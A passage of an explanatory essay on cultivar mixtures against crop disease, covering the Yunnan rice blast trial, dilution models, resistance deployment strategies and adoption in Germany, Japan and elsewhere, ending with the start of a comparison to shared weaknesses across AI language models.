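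The team concluded that their results support using diversity on a large scale. That may be right, since fewer diseased fields in a district mean fewer spores blowing into each one. But the trial had no group of townships that kept growing pure stands. Its control plots stood in the middle of the mixed area, and it compared small plots a few metres apart. If the surrounding mixtures reduced the spores reaching the control plots, the trial understated the effect of mixing a whole district, but the data can't show by how much.

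Two seasons is also a short test against a fungus that adapts as fast as blast. The hybrids made up at least four-fifths of the rows, and the mixture depended on their resistance. If a new strain had overcome that resistance, most of the field would have become susceptible, and the glutinous rice would have lost its protection too. The team screened 208 varieties for useful differences in resistance and planned to add 20 to the system so that the fungus would not face the same few combinations every year.

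A field of hybrid rice alone would also have had little blast. The mixture let farmers in Yunnan grow a valuable but susceptible rice with almost no disease and little or no harm to the main crop. This result is narrower than the claim that diverse fields are healthier. Diversity helped because one of the two varieties already resisted the disease, whereas Irish potato growers apparently had no resistant variety in 1845.

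Mundt, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, also cautions that successful trials of this kind become well known, while failures may go unpublished. He adds that large-scale experiments with replicated treatments and controls are usually too expensive or too difficult to run. That makes the Yunnan trial valuable despite its gaps, but leaves few others to check it against.

### What farmers gained

For the survey of adopters in July 2000, economists at IRRI and members of the research team also interviewed 30 farmers who had not adopted the mixtures. After cash costs, adopters earned 320 dollars more per hectare in 1999 than non-adopters. They needed about 17 extra days of labour per hectare, mainly because they had to transplant and harvest the two kinds of rice separately, but higher sales and lower spending on pesticide more than paid for the extra labour.

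The comparison between adopters and non-adopters probably exaggerates the benefit, because the two groups already differed before the trial. In 1999 adopters spent 10.50 dollars per hectare on pesticide, 32 dollars less than the 42.92 that non-adopters spent. But the adopters had spent only about 18.60 in 1996, before anyone had adopted the mixtures as part of the project, so their own spending fell by about 8 dollars. Their net return rose by 162 dollars over the same three years, half the difference in net return between the groups. The comparison with 1996 may understate what the mixtures contributed, however, because the price of glutinous rice fell by 29 percent over that period.

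The survey's estimate of a 7 percent gain in total yield is less useful than the figures from the trial plots. It seems to add the yield of a hectare of glutinous rice to that of a hectare of hybrid rice, although the farmers who had not adopted the mixtures grew the two on separate land.

### Spread and later history

The practice spread quickly. Mundt, citing Zhu, gives 25,000 hectares in 2000 and 100,000 in 2001. The team itself reported a higher figure for 2000, 42,500 hectares in 40 counties. The 2001 area was about an eighth of all the rice land in Yunnan.

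Farmers liked the method, but local government also pushed it hard. After a field day in July 1999, the agricultural bureau of Honghe, the prefecture that includes Shiping and Jianshui, made the mixtures a priority and set its 13 counties a joint target of 13,333 hectares for the next year. Officials signed agreements with the levels of government below them, and the prefecture ran 286 training courses in 2000. According to the 2009 thesis, contact with extension workers, who advise farmers on new methods, was one of the main influences on whether farmers adopted the mixtures and how much land they planted with them. The speed of the spread is therefore weaker evidence of the benefit than if farmers had adopted the method entirely on their own.

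Nine other provinces signed agreements to run demonstrations, and by 2002, according to Rice Today, ten had evaluated the method. Sichuan planned to expand it to nearly 70,000 hectares that year. In Yunnan, farmers began to replace the glutinous rice with 26 other traditional varieties that were good to eat but too susceptible to blast to grow alone. Zhu reports that the mixtures helped to bring back several aromatic varieties that farmers had largely given up, so the method gave farmers a reason to preserve the diversity it relied on.

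The choice of row ratio involves a trade-off, because more glutinous rows produce more of the expensive grain but put susceptible plants closer together. With four rows of hybrid to each row of glutinous rice, a fifth of the rows are glutinous, and with six it is a seventh. In later plot experiments over two years, the amount of blast control varied with the arrangement. Zhu writes that some farmers successfully adapted the recommended layout to their own needs.

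The price of glutinous rice fell as more farmers grew it, and the economists warned that this might slow adoption unless the province found buyers elsewhere. They assumed in their forecast that the benefits would end in 2007, by which time new pest problems might have made the mixtures obsolete. The system also depended on Chinese farmers harvesting by hand, which let them cut the two kinds of rice separately, two weeks apart. A combine harvester would mix the grain, and the extra days of work cost more wherever rural wages have risen.

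How much of this rice farmers still plant is unclear, but one of the four pairs from the 1998 trial still reduces blast. *Rice Varieties Intercropping Induced Soil Metabolic and Microbial Recruiting* (2024) grew that pair, Huangkenuo and Shanyou 63. The disease index for Huangkenuo, a combined measure of how many panicles had blast and how badly, was 6.4 when it grew alone and 2.0 in the mixture, a reduction of 69 percent. The index for Shanyou 63 also fell, from 3.1 to 2.0, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study suggests that growing the two together may also reduce blast by changing the chemistry and microbes of the soil in ways that strengthen resistance.

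The reduction in the 2024 study is large but well below 94 percent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the studies scored blast differently and the later one had less disease. The original trial also covered whole townships, which may have made the mixtures more effective. A farmer who plants this mixture today can expect much less blast on the glutinous rice, but perhaps not the near-disappearance that occurred in Yunnan in 1998.

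## Why mixing cultivars slows disease, and when it stops working

Mixing varieties nearly eliminated blast from susceptible rice in Yunnan but gave susceptible corn no extra protection in Georgia. In a 1969 study of stem rust in mixed stands of oats, the plant pathologist K.J. Leonard published a short formula that helps explain how both results are possible.

### The dilution effect

*Epidemiology in Mixed Host Populations* (Garrett and Mundt, 1999) restates Leonard's model in its simplest form. A field contains one race of a pathogen and two kinds of plant, one susceptible and the other immune, and spores land on them at random. If each lesion in a pure susceptible stand causes R new lesions per cycle of infection, one lesion leads to Rⁿ new ones after n cycles. If immune plants replace some of the susceptible ones, leaving a fraction m of the field susceptible, only that fraction of the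 spores lands on plants they can infect. Each lesion then causes mR new ones per cycle and leads to (mR)ⁿ after n cycles. If both fields started with the same number of lesions per susceptible plant, each susceptible plant in the mixture now has mⁿ times as much disease as one in the pure stand.

In a half-and-half mixture, disease on susceptible plants is 50 percent of the pure-stand level after one cycle, 25 percent after two and about 3 percent after five. With only a fifth of the plants susceptible, roughly as in Yunnan, disease would be 96 percent below the pure-stand level after two cycles.

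Garrett and Mundt measure the benefit of mixing by comparing a mixture with the average of its cultivars grown separately, weighted by each cultivar's share of the field. The Georgia corn losses matched that average.

The first resistant plants help the most. Over five cycles, replacing a tenth of a susceptible stand with immune plants reduces disease on the remaining plants by 41 percent. Cutting the susceptible share from 50 to 40 percent lowers disease only from 3 to 1 percent of the level in a fully susceptible stand.

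The epidemic's growth rate per cycle is log(mR) = log R + log m, so it should fall linearly with the logarithm of the susceptible fraction, m. Mundt's chapter in the volume by Mew and colleagues cites experiments on several leaf diseases of cereals that confirmed this. Burdon and Chilvers (1977), in *Controlled environment experiments on epidemic rates of barley mildew*, found the same relationship in mixtures of barley with wheat, which the mildew does not infect. Their controls, which the Yunnan trial lacked, showed that most of the slowing came from the lower density of barley plants.

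Leonard's model also implies a threshold at mR = 1. Below it, each lesion produces fewer than one new lesion on average, and the disease dies out. Above it, the disease grows more slowly than in a pure stand. If R is 5, susceptible plants must make up less than a fifth of the field for the disease to die out. Cultivar mixtures usually have only two to four components, according to Mundt, so a race that can infect one component can usually infect at least a quarter of the field. Such mixtures are therefore more likely to slow a fast disease than to stop it.

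### What weakens the effect

Many spores land on the plant that produced them, which pathologists call autoinfection. Resistant neighbours cannot prevent it, because the spores are already on a plant they can infect. If half the spores stay on their own plant and the rest land at random in a half-and-half mixture, the share that lands on susceptible plants each cycle is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5), or 0.75. After five cycles, disease on those plants is about 24 percent of the pure-stand level, compared with 3 percent if all the spores landed at random. If nine-tenths of the spores stay, the figure is 77 percent.

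Autoinfection can also make the threshold impossible to reach. If R is 5 and half the spores stay on the plant that produced them, each lesion causes 2.5 new ones on that plant, however few susceptible plants the field contains. The disease will keep growing on each infected susceptible plant until it runs out of healthy leaf.

A mixture slows disease less when more spores land on the cultivar they came from. This happens with large plants, which catch more of their own spores than small ones do, and with diseases spread by splashing rain, which carries spores less far than wind. Planting each cultivar in blocks has a similar effect, because spores that leave one plant tend to land on another of the same cultivar. Lesions that keep growing also weaken a mixture, because they spread through tissue that is already susceptible. In experiments that held the environment and the length of the infection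 cycle constant, wheat mixtures reduced leaf rust, which has small lesions of fixed size, about twice as much as yellow rust, whose lesions expand.

Mixtures reduce disease less when there are few cycles of infection, because the reduction compounds with each cycle. In one cycle, a half-and-half mixture can at most halve the disease on susceptible plants. Panama disease spreads slowly through the soil and its host plant is large, so a mixed banana plantation would probably benefit much less than a mixed rice field. Some soil-borne diseases don't fit this pattern. Garrett and Mundt cite large, unexplained reductions in soil-borne stem rots where farmers grew different cereal species together.

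The formula assumes that the pathogen never runs out of healthy leaf. Suppose disease covers 0.1 percent of the susceptible leaf area and grows tenfold per cycle in a pure stand, but fivefold in a half-and-half mixture. After three cycles, it covers all the susceptible leaf area in the pure stand and 12.5 percent in the mixture. After five cycles, it covers all of it in both. If disease starts at 10 percent instead, after one cycle it covers all of the pure stand and 50 percent of the susceptible leaf area in the mixture, so the gap never exceeds 50 percentage points. Real epidemics slow down gradually as healthy leaf becomes scarce, but disease levels in the two stands still diverge and then converge. The measured benefit therefore depends partly on when researchers score the plants.

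In a case Mundt describes, researchers grew wheat plots with 40 percent susceptible plants and exposed them to stem rust, which often starts late in the season and then spreads fast. Leonard's formula predicted a 75 percent reduction in disease, but a version that allowed for the limited amount of leaf tissue predicted 26 percent, very close to what the researchers found.

Spores from outside the field also reduce the benefit, because resistant plants inside it don't change how many arrive. In one part of Ecuador where farmers grow potatoes all year, mixtures had no visible effect on late blight, apparently because so many spores blew in from other fields. Mixtures reduced the disease more at a site farther from commercial potato growing.

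Small experimental plots often have several of these problems at once. Researchers tend to infect them heavily to make sure the disease takes hold, which leaves fewer cycles of infection in which a mixture can slow it. Spores also drift in from plots planted only with susceptible cultivars. Garrett and Mundt report that mixtures reduced disease by an average of only 50 percent in small-plot studies, about half the reduction in the Yunnan trial. The same problems may have hidden a benefit in the Georgia plots.

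Mixtures may have a further advantage in large fields. Early models assumed that the edge of a diseased patch advances at a constant speed, so the difference in speed between a mixture and a pure stand would be the same at any distance. Ferrandino argued in 1993 that the edge should accelerate when spores rise out of the crop into moving air. The experiments that seemed to support the early models had followed the disease for 2 metres or less. Mundt reports unpublished work on wheat yellow rust over 33 metres, in which the disease sped up with distance, and more so in the pure stand than in the mixture.

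Garrett and Mundt list five traits that favour mixtures: small host plants, spores that travel well, small lesions, short infection cycles and a pathogen whose races specialise on particular cultivars. Rice blast has all five, so Yunnan was close to an ideal case. Late blight of potato has three, and a soil-borne *Rhizoctonia* fungus of wheat has only one. Nobody knows how much each trait matters, so the list can't be used to predict how much a mixture will reduce disease.

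Mixing slows disease less when the resistant cultivar is only partly resistant. If a spore landing on it is z times as likely to cause disease as one landing on the susceptible cultivar, mⁿ becomes approximately [m + (1 − m)z]ⁿ. In a half-and-half mixture with z = 0.5, the factor per cycle is again 0.75. The more resistant cultivar may also suffer more disease than it would alone, because its neighbours produce more spores. In some trials of partly resistant cultivars, mixing increased total disease.

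### Why a common shock is different

Dilution depends on disease passing from plant to plant. A common shock, such as a late frost, reaches all exposed units at once without passing between them. If half the plants in a field are tender and a frost kills every tender plant, the field loses half its plants instead of all of them, but each tender plant is as likely to die as it would have been in a field of its own kind. Under Leonard's assumptions, by contrast, a half-and-half mixture would have less than 2 percent as much disease in the whole field after five cycles as a pure susceptible stand.

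Mixing can still spread the risk of a shock that destroys a whole cultivar. Suppose two cultivars are vulnerable to different, unrelated shocks, each with a 10 percent chance of striking in a given year and destroying the cultivar it affects. A farmer who plants only one cultivar loses the whole crop in 10 percent of years. A farmer who plants half of each loses half the crop in 18 percent of years and all of it in 1 percent. The average loss is 10 percent either way, but a total loss is much rarer with the mixture. If both cultivars are vulnerable to the same shock, mixing them gives no protection against it.

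Surviving plants sometimes make up part of the lost yield by using the space and light that damaged plants leave. Mundt describes soybean mixtures in soil infested with a root pathogen. At four of six sites, they yielded as much as the resistant line alone, even though the susceptible plants lost up to 35 percent of their yield. This benefit comes from competition between plants and doesn't require the mixture to slow the disease.

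A crop epidemic can combine a common shock with spread from plant to plant. Spores that blow in from another district reach every exposed plant directly, like a frost, and the lesions they cause then spread the disease within the field. The more of the damage the incoming spores cause directly, the closer the loss is to being proportional to the number of susceptible plants.

### Races that can attack several cultivars

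In most mixtures on farms, each cultivar resists some races of the pathogen but not others. In an equal mixture of five cultivars, the susceptible fraction is one-fifth for a race that can infect only one of them, but 1 for a race that can infect all five, so the field is effectively a monoculture for that race. Plant pathologists call a race complex if it can overcome several resistance genes.

A complex race can infect more of the plants in a mixture, so selection favours it unless the changes that let it do so also reduce its growth or reproduction. This may happen when the pathogen escapes detection by losing or changing a molecule that was useful to it.

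Even a moderate reproductive penalty for overcoming resistance genes can greatly delay a complex race. Suppose each resistance gene a race overcomes reduces its reproduction by a fraction c, and a field contains equal numbers of two cultivars with different resistance genes. While healthy leaf is plentiful, a complex race that can infect both cultivars multiplies 2(1 − c) times as fast per cycle as the races that can infect only one. If the complex race starts a million times rarer than the others, it catches up in about 20 cycles with no penalty and about 76 with a penalty of 40 percent. With a penalty of 50 percent, it has no advantage.

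Clin, Grognard and colleagues (2022), in *Host mixtures for plant disease control*, modelled the long-run outcome for mixtures of more cultivars. In their model, R is the number of infections one diseased plant would cause before harvest if every plant were susceptible and the race had no fitness penalty. The table applies their formula to an equal mixture of five cultivars, with R = 5 and a 30 percent fitness penalty for each resistance gene overcome.

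| Cultivars the race can infect | Infections caused if it could infect every plant | Share of plants it can infect | Infections caused in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 20% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 40% | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.72 | 60% | 1.03 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 80% | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 100% | 0.84 |

The races that can infect three cultivars do best, because those that can infect fewer have too few plants available and those that can infect more lose too much fitness. Clin and colleagues say that about five cultivars are enough to eradicate the disease, but their threshold is slightly above five, so strictly a sixth is needed. If each race could infect only one cultivar, four cultivars would be enough. If being able to infect more cultivars did not reduce fitness, the race that can infect all of them would take over, and adding more cultivars with single resistance genes would not eradicate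 the disease.

Induced resistance, in which a failed infection makes a plant better able to resist later ones, helps keep disease low. In Clin and colleagues' model, with R = 20 and a cost of 50 percent, keeping disease below 10 percent of plants took nine cultivars without induced resistance and five with it. In a mixture of two cultivars, induced resistance reduced the share of diseased plants from 80 to 40 percent. The model assumes a crop that grows all year and a pathogen that reproduces clonally, so these numbers are not a guide for annual cereals.

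Mixtures may work better when the cultivars are planted in unequal shares. *The proportion of resistant hosts in mixtures should be biased towards the resistance with the lowest breaking cost* models two cultivars, each with its own resistance gene. In one case, a 50:50 mixture reduced disease compared with a monoculture but favoured a race that could infect both cultivars. A ratio of about 30:70 could keep that race out, probably because a pathogen gains less from being able to infect a second cultivar when that cultivar is scarce.

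These predictions depend heavily on the cost of virulence, and the evidence for that cost is mixed. Clin and colleagues cite measured costs in bacteria, fungi, viruses and other parasites. But Mundt calls the evidence for a general cost very weak, citing a review by Parlevliet that found no overall link between virulence and poorer reproduction. Parlevliet suggested that a mutation may carry a cost at first, which later mutations remove, as happens in some antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Both views could be right if costs are real for some genes but often temporary. A mixture that keeps complex races rare at first might then become less effective over time.

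Other processes may slow complex races even if their extra virulence does not permanently reduce their fitness. A pathogen that adapts to one cultivar's genetic background may do less well on the next, and a rare race may die out by chance between seasons. Most models leave out these processes and generally predict that complex races will eventually dominate, though perhaps slowly enough for growers to manage by changing the cultivars in the mixture.

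Experiments have not settled the question. In a greenhouse study that Mundt describes, a rust fungus went through 12 generations on wheat multilines, which are mixtures of lines bred to be nearly identical except in their resistance genes. Races that could overcome three of the five resistance genes became common, while those that could overcome four or five stayed rare. This looks like the intermediate result that Clin and colleagues predict. But the same races also increased on a susceptible wheat with none of the five genes, so the multilines may not have been the cause.

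### Four ways to deploy resistance genes

A resistance gene should stay effective longer in a mixture than in a monoculture covering the same total area, because fewer plants carry it. A breeder with two good genes has a harder choice. The breeder can put them in separate cultivars, planted together in each field (a mixture), in different fields (a mosaic) or in different years (a rotation), or can combine both in one cultivar (pyramiding).

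Pyramiding puts two resistance genes in one cultivar, so a race needs two mutations to infect it. If each mutation has a one in 10 million chance of arising in a given spore, and they arise independently, the chance of both arising at once is one in 100 trillion. A race that can already overcome one of the genes needs only one more mutation, so the advantage shrinks if such a race is common, for instance because nearby farmers grow a cultivar with that gene alone.

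*Mosaics, mixtures, rotations or pyramiding* (Rimbaud, Papaïx and colleagues, 2018) compared the four strategies in its title using a computer model based on cereal rusts. Each run followed the disease for 48 seasons across about 150 fields in a 2 by 2 kilometre area. Some fields had a susceptible cultivar and the rest had the two resistance genes, deployed in one of the four ways. The researchers varied the share of resistant fields, how they were clustered, the chance of mutation and the fitness penalty of virulence across 180,000 runs.

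Pyramiding generally lasted longest. When the chance of each mutation was one in 10 million, the pathogen usually overcame a cultivar with one gene within the 48 seasons but never overcame one with both. When the chance was one in 10,000, a single gene failed in less than a year and the pyramid usually failed within the 48 seasons. At this higher rate, mixtures, mosaics and rotations could delay a race that overcomes both genes for longer than pyramiding could. One possible reason is that only such a race can infect a pyramided cultivar, so it faces no competition there from simpler races.

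How long a resistance gene lasted did not reliably predict how much disease the crop suffered. All four strategies controlled disease equally well in the short term, and rotation did best after the pathogen had overcome both genes. Rimbaud and colleagues conclude that no strategy is best in every situation. Their model assumed that both genes gave complete protection at first. It also left out one of the main ways mixtures can protect yield, which is that healthy plants can make up for the losses of diseased neighbours.

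The layout of a mosaic affects how well it works. *Epidemiological and evolutionary management of plant resistance*, another modelling study, found that resistance was more effective when infections often passed between fields, because some spores from susceptible fields then landed on resistant plants and failed. Dividing the same area into more, smaller fields increases this effect. Mundt and Brophy (1988) had similarly calculated that diversity controls disease better when a crop is divided into more genetically uniform units. A district of many small fields may therefore get some of the benefit of a mixture without farmers having to harvest two cultivars together.

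Testing these strategies on real farms would take large areas and many years. Rimbaud and colleagues knew of only one experiment that compared several of them, on peppers attacked by root-knot nematodes, which are tiny soil worms. Pyramiding worked best, followed by rotation and then mixtures. The ranking might differ for a wind-borne fungus, which a mixture has more chance to dilute.

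## Cultivar mixtures on other farms

Farmers in Europe, Japan and the United States have also grown mixtures over large areas. The mixtures have usually had less disease than pure stands, but the average reductions are well below those in Yunnan. Yields have typically risen by a few percent.

### East Germany's barley mixtures

By the late 1970s powdery mildew was overcoming the resistance of East Germany's new barley varieties faster and faster, and western fungicides were expensive. According to Wolfe, these two problems led the government to introduce mixtures nationwide. The mixtures covered about a third of the spring barley area in 1985, 46 percent in 1986 and 92 percent, or 360,000 hectares, in 1990.

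Mundt reports that the share of barley fields with severe mildew fell from about 50 percent to 10 percent over the decade, while the share that farmers sprayed with fungicide fell by about two thirds. The French plant pathologist de Vallavieille-Pope (2004), in *Management of disease resistance diversity of cultivars of a species*, puts both declines at 80 percent, which matches Mundt's figures for mildew but is a larger drop in spraying.

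Neighbouring countries that did not diversify their barley had no similar decline in mildew, so good weather is unlikely to explain it. New resistance genes are harder to rule out as a partial cause. Breeders released several barleys with fresh mildew resistance in the mid-1980s, and East German policy was to grow new releases only in mixtures, to make their resistance last. There was therefore probably no large area of the same varieties in pure stands to compare with the mixtures.

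All four mixtures on sale in 1986 relied partly on the same three resistance genes (mlo, Mla12 and Mla13), so a farmer who switched from one mixture to another still exposed the mildew to much the same combination.

Races able to attack several of the varieties tended to become more common in the mixed fields, but mildew stayed low. *Recent developments in using variety mixtures to control powdery mildew of barley* (Wolfe, 1991) describes a similar result from a long-term experiment with four barley varieties and the four three-way mixtures they can form. The mildew blowing in from outside increasingly included strains that could attack more than one variety in each mixture, yet the mixtures kept their yield advantage. East Germany grew its mixtures for less than a decade, so it is unclear how long they would have kept mildew low.

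The programme stopped when Germany reunified in 1990. The mixtures were still controlling mildew, and East Germany had exported much of the barley to western Europe for malting, so neither disease nor poor quality seems to have ended it. Wolfe does not explain the decision, but a likely reason is that western fungicides became easier to afford, which removed one of the government's original motives. Farmers went back to single varieties, sprayed much more and came to depend heavily on the mlo gene.

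### Japan's rice multilines

Koshihikari is Japan's most prized non-glutinous rice and is extremely susceptible to blast. Farmers used to spray it more than four times a season. Mixing it with other cultivars would have changed the taste, so breeders in Niigata, a prefecture on the west coast, developed a multiline instead. They crossed Koshihikari with rice that carried resistance genes, then crossed the offspring back to Koshihikari five to seven times. This gave them seven nearly identical lines with different resistance genes. Ishizaki, Matsui and Harasawa (2005) found no significant difference between the multiline and the original in yield, ripening date, grain quality or overall eating quality.

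Niigata replaced all 94,000 hectares of its Koshihikari with the multiline in 2005. *Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines* (Ishikawa, Kuroda and colleagues, 2022) describes how the prefecture manages it. The seed contains four of the seven lines at a time. Two lines that are susceptible to common local races make up 30 percent of the seed, and two that resist nearly all of those races make up the other 70 percent. The susceptible plants are included to keep the old races going, because these compete with any new race that could attack the resistant lines.

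Each year officials collect diseased leaves and panicles from across the prefecture and identify the races in them. A committee then decides whether to change the resistant lines, which it has done every two to three years. It must decide at least two years ahead because seed growers need that long to multiply the new mixture.

The average occurrence of leaf blast fell from 46 percent in 1995–2004 to 9.5 percent in 2005–2019, and that of panicle blast fell from 53 percent to 9.6 percent. Fungicide use also fell, although Ishikawa and colleagues give the reduction as two-thirds in their summary and about one-third in their results. These figures compare the same prefecture before and after the change, without a control area that kept ordinary Koshihikari. Careful seed production may also have helped by keeping infected seed out of farmers' fields.

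Most of the improvement probably came from having fewer susceptible plants. If the susceptible 30 percent had stayed as diseased as before, total disease would have fallen by 70 percent. It fell by about 80 percent, which implies that each susceptible plant had roughly a third less disease. This calculation is rough because it treats the occurrence figures as a measure of total disease. A field of only resistant plants would have had even less blast, but probably only for a few years.

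The fungus adapted only to the part of the multiline that was already susceptible. Before 2005, the most common race could infect ordinary Koshihikari but none of the new lines. That race quickly became scarce, and one that could infect both susceptible lines took over, but it could still infect only 30 percent of the plants.

In *Verification of durability of true resistance to rice blast in Koshihikari multiline*, Ishikawa, Hori and colleagues (2023) followed places where races that could attack the resistant lines had appeared. These races became more common when farmers planted a lot of rice susceptible to them and declined sharply when the prefecture replaced the susceptible lines. After two or three years with only 30 percent of the multiline susceptible, the researchers could no longer find these races, even when the susceptible share rose again. This suggests that Niigata can rest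 a resistance gene and use it again later, instead of constantly having to find new ones.

An earlier multiline shows how changing the proportions works. In 1995 Miyagi, a prefecture in northern Japan, introduced a multiline of another popular rice, Sasanishiki. One race of blast could infect two of its three lines, and those two made up 70 percent of the seed. Miyagi cut their share to 60 percent in 1996 and 20 percent in 1997, when it added a fourth line. Farmers sprayed the multiline for blast once a season instead of the usual four or five times. But it never spread as widely as Niigata's. It covered about 5,500 hectares in 1997 and only about 1,400 a few years later.

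Experiments with the Sasanishiki lines suggest that, without such changes, races able to infect more than one line can come to dominate a mixture. In the volume by Mew and colleagues, the plant pathologist S. Koizumi describes growing mixtures in small plots with severe natural blast. In a mixture of two lines, races that could infect both were dominant by the second season. Two races also came to dominate a mixture of four lines, and one of them could infect three of the four. In a ten-component mixture, however, the dominant race from 1993 to 1995 could infect only three components.

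### Average effects on disease and yield

Koizumi also compiled 42 Japanese comparisons between rice mixtures and the average of their components grown alone. The mixtures contained equal shares of two to ten components, and some of the comparisons did not cover every measure.

| Measure | Comparisons | Average effect of mixing | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf blast | 38 | 52% less | 51% more to 97% less |
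| Panicle blast | 42 | 26% less | 44% more to 86% less |
| Yield | 34 | 9.2% more | 11.4% less to 28.1% more |

Mixing usually helped, but panicle blast was worse in the mixture in seven of the 42 comparisons, and yield was lower in four of the 34. Ten-component mixtures reduced leaf blast by 74 percent on average, compared with 48 percent for two-component mixtures. But only four comparisons had ten components, and their yield gains were no larger.

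Results in other cereals vary just as much. De Vallavieille-Pope reports that mixtures typically reduce rusts and powdery mildew by 40 to 80 percent, but reduce septoria, a group of wheat leaf diseases, by only 6 to 27 percent. Most wheat cultivars have only partial resistance to septoria, which makes mixing less effective. Even for powdery mildew, against which mixtures should work well, Mundt cites reductions from 4 to 89 percent.

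The effect on yield is smaller and more consistent. Danish advisers ran more than 230 trials of spring barley mixtures between 1979 and 1991. Without fungicide, the mixtures yielded 1 to 7 percent more than their components grown alone, with an average of 3 percent. *Krankheits und Ertragseffekte von Sortenmischungen*, a German account of mixtures, gives a long-run gain of 1 to 3 percent, based on experience in East Germany, the United States, Poland and Switzerland.

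Mixtures did little to reduce mildew in Denmark in years when the disease was scarce. Their yield advantage also shrank in the mid-1990s, probably because several of the barley's resistance genes were still working well. If every component already resists the local mildew races, mixing them cannot reduce disease much further, although it may still help protect the resistance genes.

Mixtures can also make yields steadier, because cultivars differ in how they respond to drought, cold and poor soil as well as disease. In French farm trials covering 15 combinations of site and year, wheat mixtures had some of the most stable yields. Where drought struck before flowering, the mixture yielded more than its best cultivar grown alone.

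### Why the Yunnan results were larger

Panicle blast fell by 94 percent on Yunnan's glutinous rice and by an average of 26 percent in the Japanese mixtures. The yield gains were much closer. Yunnan's 89 percent gain applied only to the glutinous rice, so it is fairer to compare Japan's 9.2 percent with Yunnan's gain of about a tenth over growing hybrid rice alone, part of which came from the extra rows.

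The choice of plants probably explains much of the difference in disease. In Yunnan, only about a fifth of the plants were highly susceptible. Most Japanese mixtures had two components in equal shares, so a race that could infect one component could infect half the plants, and some races could infect both. Most of the Japanese trials also used nearly identical lines, so they lacked the difference in height that kept Yunnan's glutinous panicles drier.

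Koizumi suggests two further reasons why panicle blast was harder to control than leaf blast in Japan. More of the spores that infect panicles probably come from the same plant, and races that cannot normally infect a resistant line can still cause some damage to its panicles.

Most of the Japanese trials also took place in small plots during severe epidemics, conditions that tend to hide the benefit of mixing, whereas Yunnan's mixtures covered whole townships.

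One of Koizumi's experiments compared cultivar mixtures with fungicide spraying. A stand of half resistant and half susceptible plants had about as little leaf blast as a sprayed stand of the susceptible cultivar, but more panicle blast. When 75 percent of the plants were resistant, panicle blast was also about as low as in the sprayed stand. Niigata's 70 percent is close to that figure, and Yunnan's 80 percent is above it.

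### Why most farmers sow a single cultivar

Buyers are a large part of the reason, because maltsters and bakers want grain that behaves evenly. De Vallavieille-Pope says that barley mixtures failed commercially in the United Kingdom mainly because people expected them to malt unevenly. In Denmark, farmers grew malting barley only as single varieties. But East Germany mixed varieties of similar malting quality and sold the malt, and people in Switzerland, Poland and the United States have used mixed grain for bread and beer. The objection is therefore partly about reputation. The objection matters less for animal feed, which has fewer quality requirements.

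Machine harvesting also limits which cultivars can be mixed. A combine cuts the whole field at once, so the components have to ripen together and stand at a similar height, a condition the Yunnan mixtures would not meet. *Crop-Variety Mixtures for Greater Yields and Robustness*, from the Swiss agricultural research centre Agroscope, advises keeping differences in such traits small to avoid problems with growing and selling the crop.

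Good mixtures also take more work to find. Twelve wheat varieties can form 66 pairs and 495 mixtures of four, and some mixtures do no better than the same varieties grown alone. De Vallavieille-Pope describes a French trial of 12 wheats in which results for pairs predicted the performance of four-way mixtures better than results for single varieties. Testing pairs first would therefore rule out many poor mixtures, but breeders normally select varieties for how well they grow alone.

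Seed rules can restrict mixtures or make them more useful. Denmark first let companies sell spring barley mixtures in 1979. Each mixture had to contain equal amounts of at least four approved varieties, with at least three different sources of mildew resistance, so companies could not sell a mixture of four varieties that all shared the same resistance gene. In 1997, Danish companies still could not legally sell mixtures of winter wheat or peas, although pea mixtures had yielded 2 to 4 percent more than their components in trials. Wolfe says multilines often do not meet the legal requirements for a variety.

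Fungicides let farmers control disease without changing what they plant or sell. In 1992 Switzerland began paying farmers 800 francs a hectare to grow cereals without fungicides, insecticides or growth regulators, and mixtures became more popular. The payment made mixtures a better alternative to spraying, though it did not require farmers to grow them.

A mixture may also yield less than the best cultivar. Suppose four wheats yield 9.0, 8.6, 8.4 and 8.0 tonnes per hectare when grown alone, an average of 8.5. A mixture that yields 3 percent more than the average produces about 8.8 tonnes, more than three of the four but less than the best. A farmer who could identify the best cultivar in advance would harvest more by growing it alone. Wolfe argues that farmers cannot identify it, because the ranking changes with the season, and that a mixture is the safest choice. His argument is weaker where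 one cultivar reliably yields the most. In Switzerland a single wheat variety covered 60 to 70 percent of the wheat area for more than ten years.

### Where mixtures have been popular

In Denmark, mixtures covered between 6 and 15 percent of the spring barley area from 1980 to 1997. Polish farmers were growing 80,000 to 90,000 hectares of barley mixtures by the late 1990s, mostly for feed.

Mixtures also became popular among American wheat growers in the 1990s. In autumn 1998 they covered 10 percent of Oregon's soft white winter wheat area and 12.7 percent of Washington's. In Kansas they covered about 6 percent of the wheat crop that season, or 227,000 hectares. By 2004, according to de Vallavieille-Pope, mixtures had reached 20 percent of all wheat in the Pacific Northwest. American farmers used them to reduce the risk of both disease and cold damage.

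Colombia began planting a coffee multiline in 1982 to control coffee leaf rust, a fungal disease, and by 2004 it covered about 300,000 hectares. According to Wolfe's booklet, almost all of the country's highest-quality coffee came from such mixtures in the 1990s. Coffee plants live for many years, so growers cannot change the mixture every two or three years as Niigata does, and the original combination of resistance genes has to last much longer.

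## Whether widely used AI models share their weaknesses

In 2025 a British farmer could have sown the country's three best-selling wheats and still relied on a single resistance gene. People who buy AI systems may face a similar problem. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, come from many companies and differ in name, price and ability. But according to *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026), they have overlapping training data, nearly identical designs and similar methods of later training. If they also share weaknesses, switching from one to another protects a buyer less than it seems to.

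### From crops to computers

Computer security specialists used the farming comparison long before anyone applied it to language models. In January 2002 John Quarterman compared the Internet with the cotton fields of the American South, which a small beetle, the boll weevil, devastated in the early twentieth century. Dash (2006), in *Monoculture Considered Harmful*, quotes the abstract of Quarterman's paper and adds that Georgia produced 2.8 million bales of cotton in the year before the weevil arrived in 1915, and that less than ten years later it produced 600,000.

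Dash blames the losses on nearly all the cotton being one species, and says the southern farm economy began to recover only when farmers planted other crops, notably peanuts. The South's dependence on cotton resembles Ireland's dependence on the potato more than Ireland's choice of potato varieties. Peanuts helped because the weevil does not live on them, and a wider range of cottons might not have helped at all.

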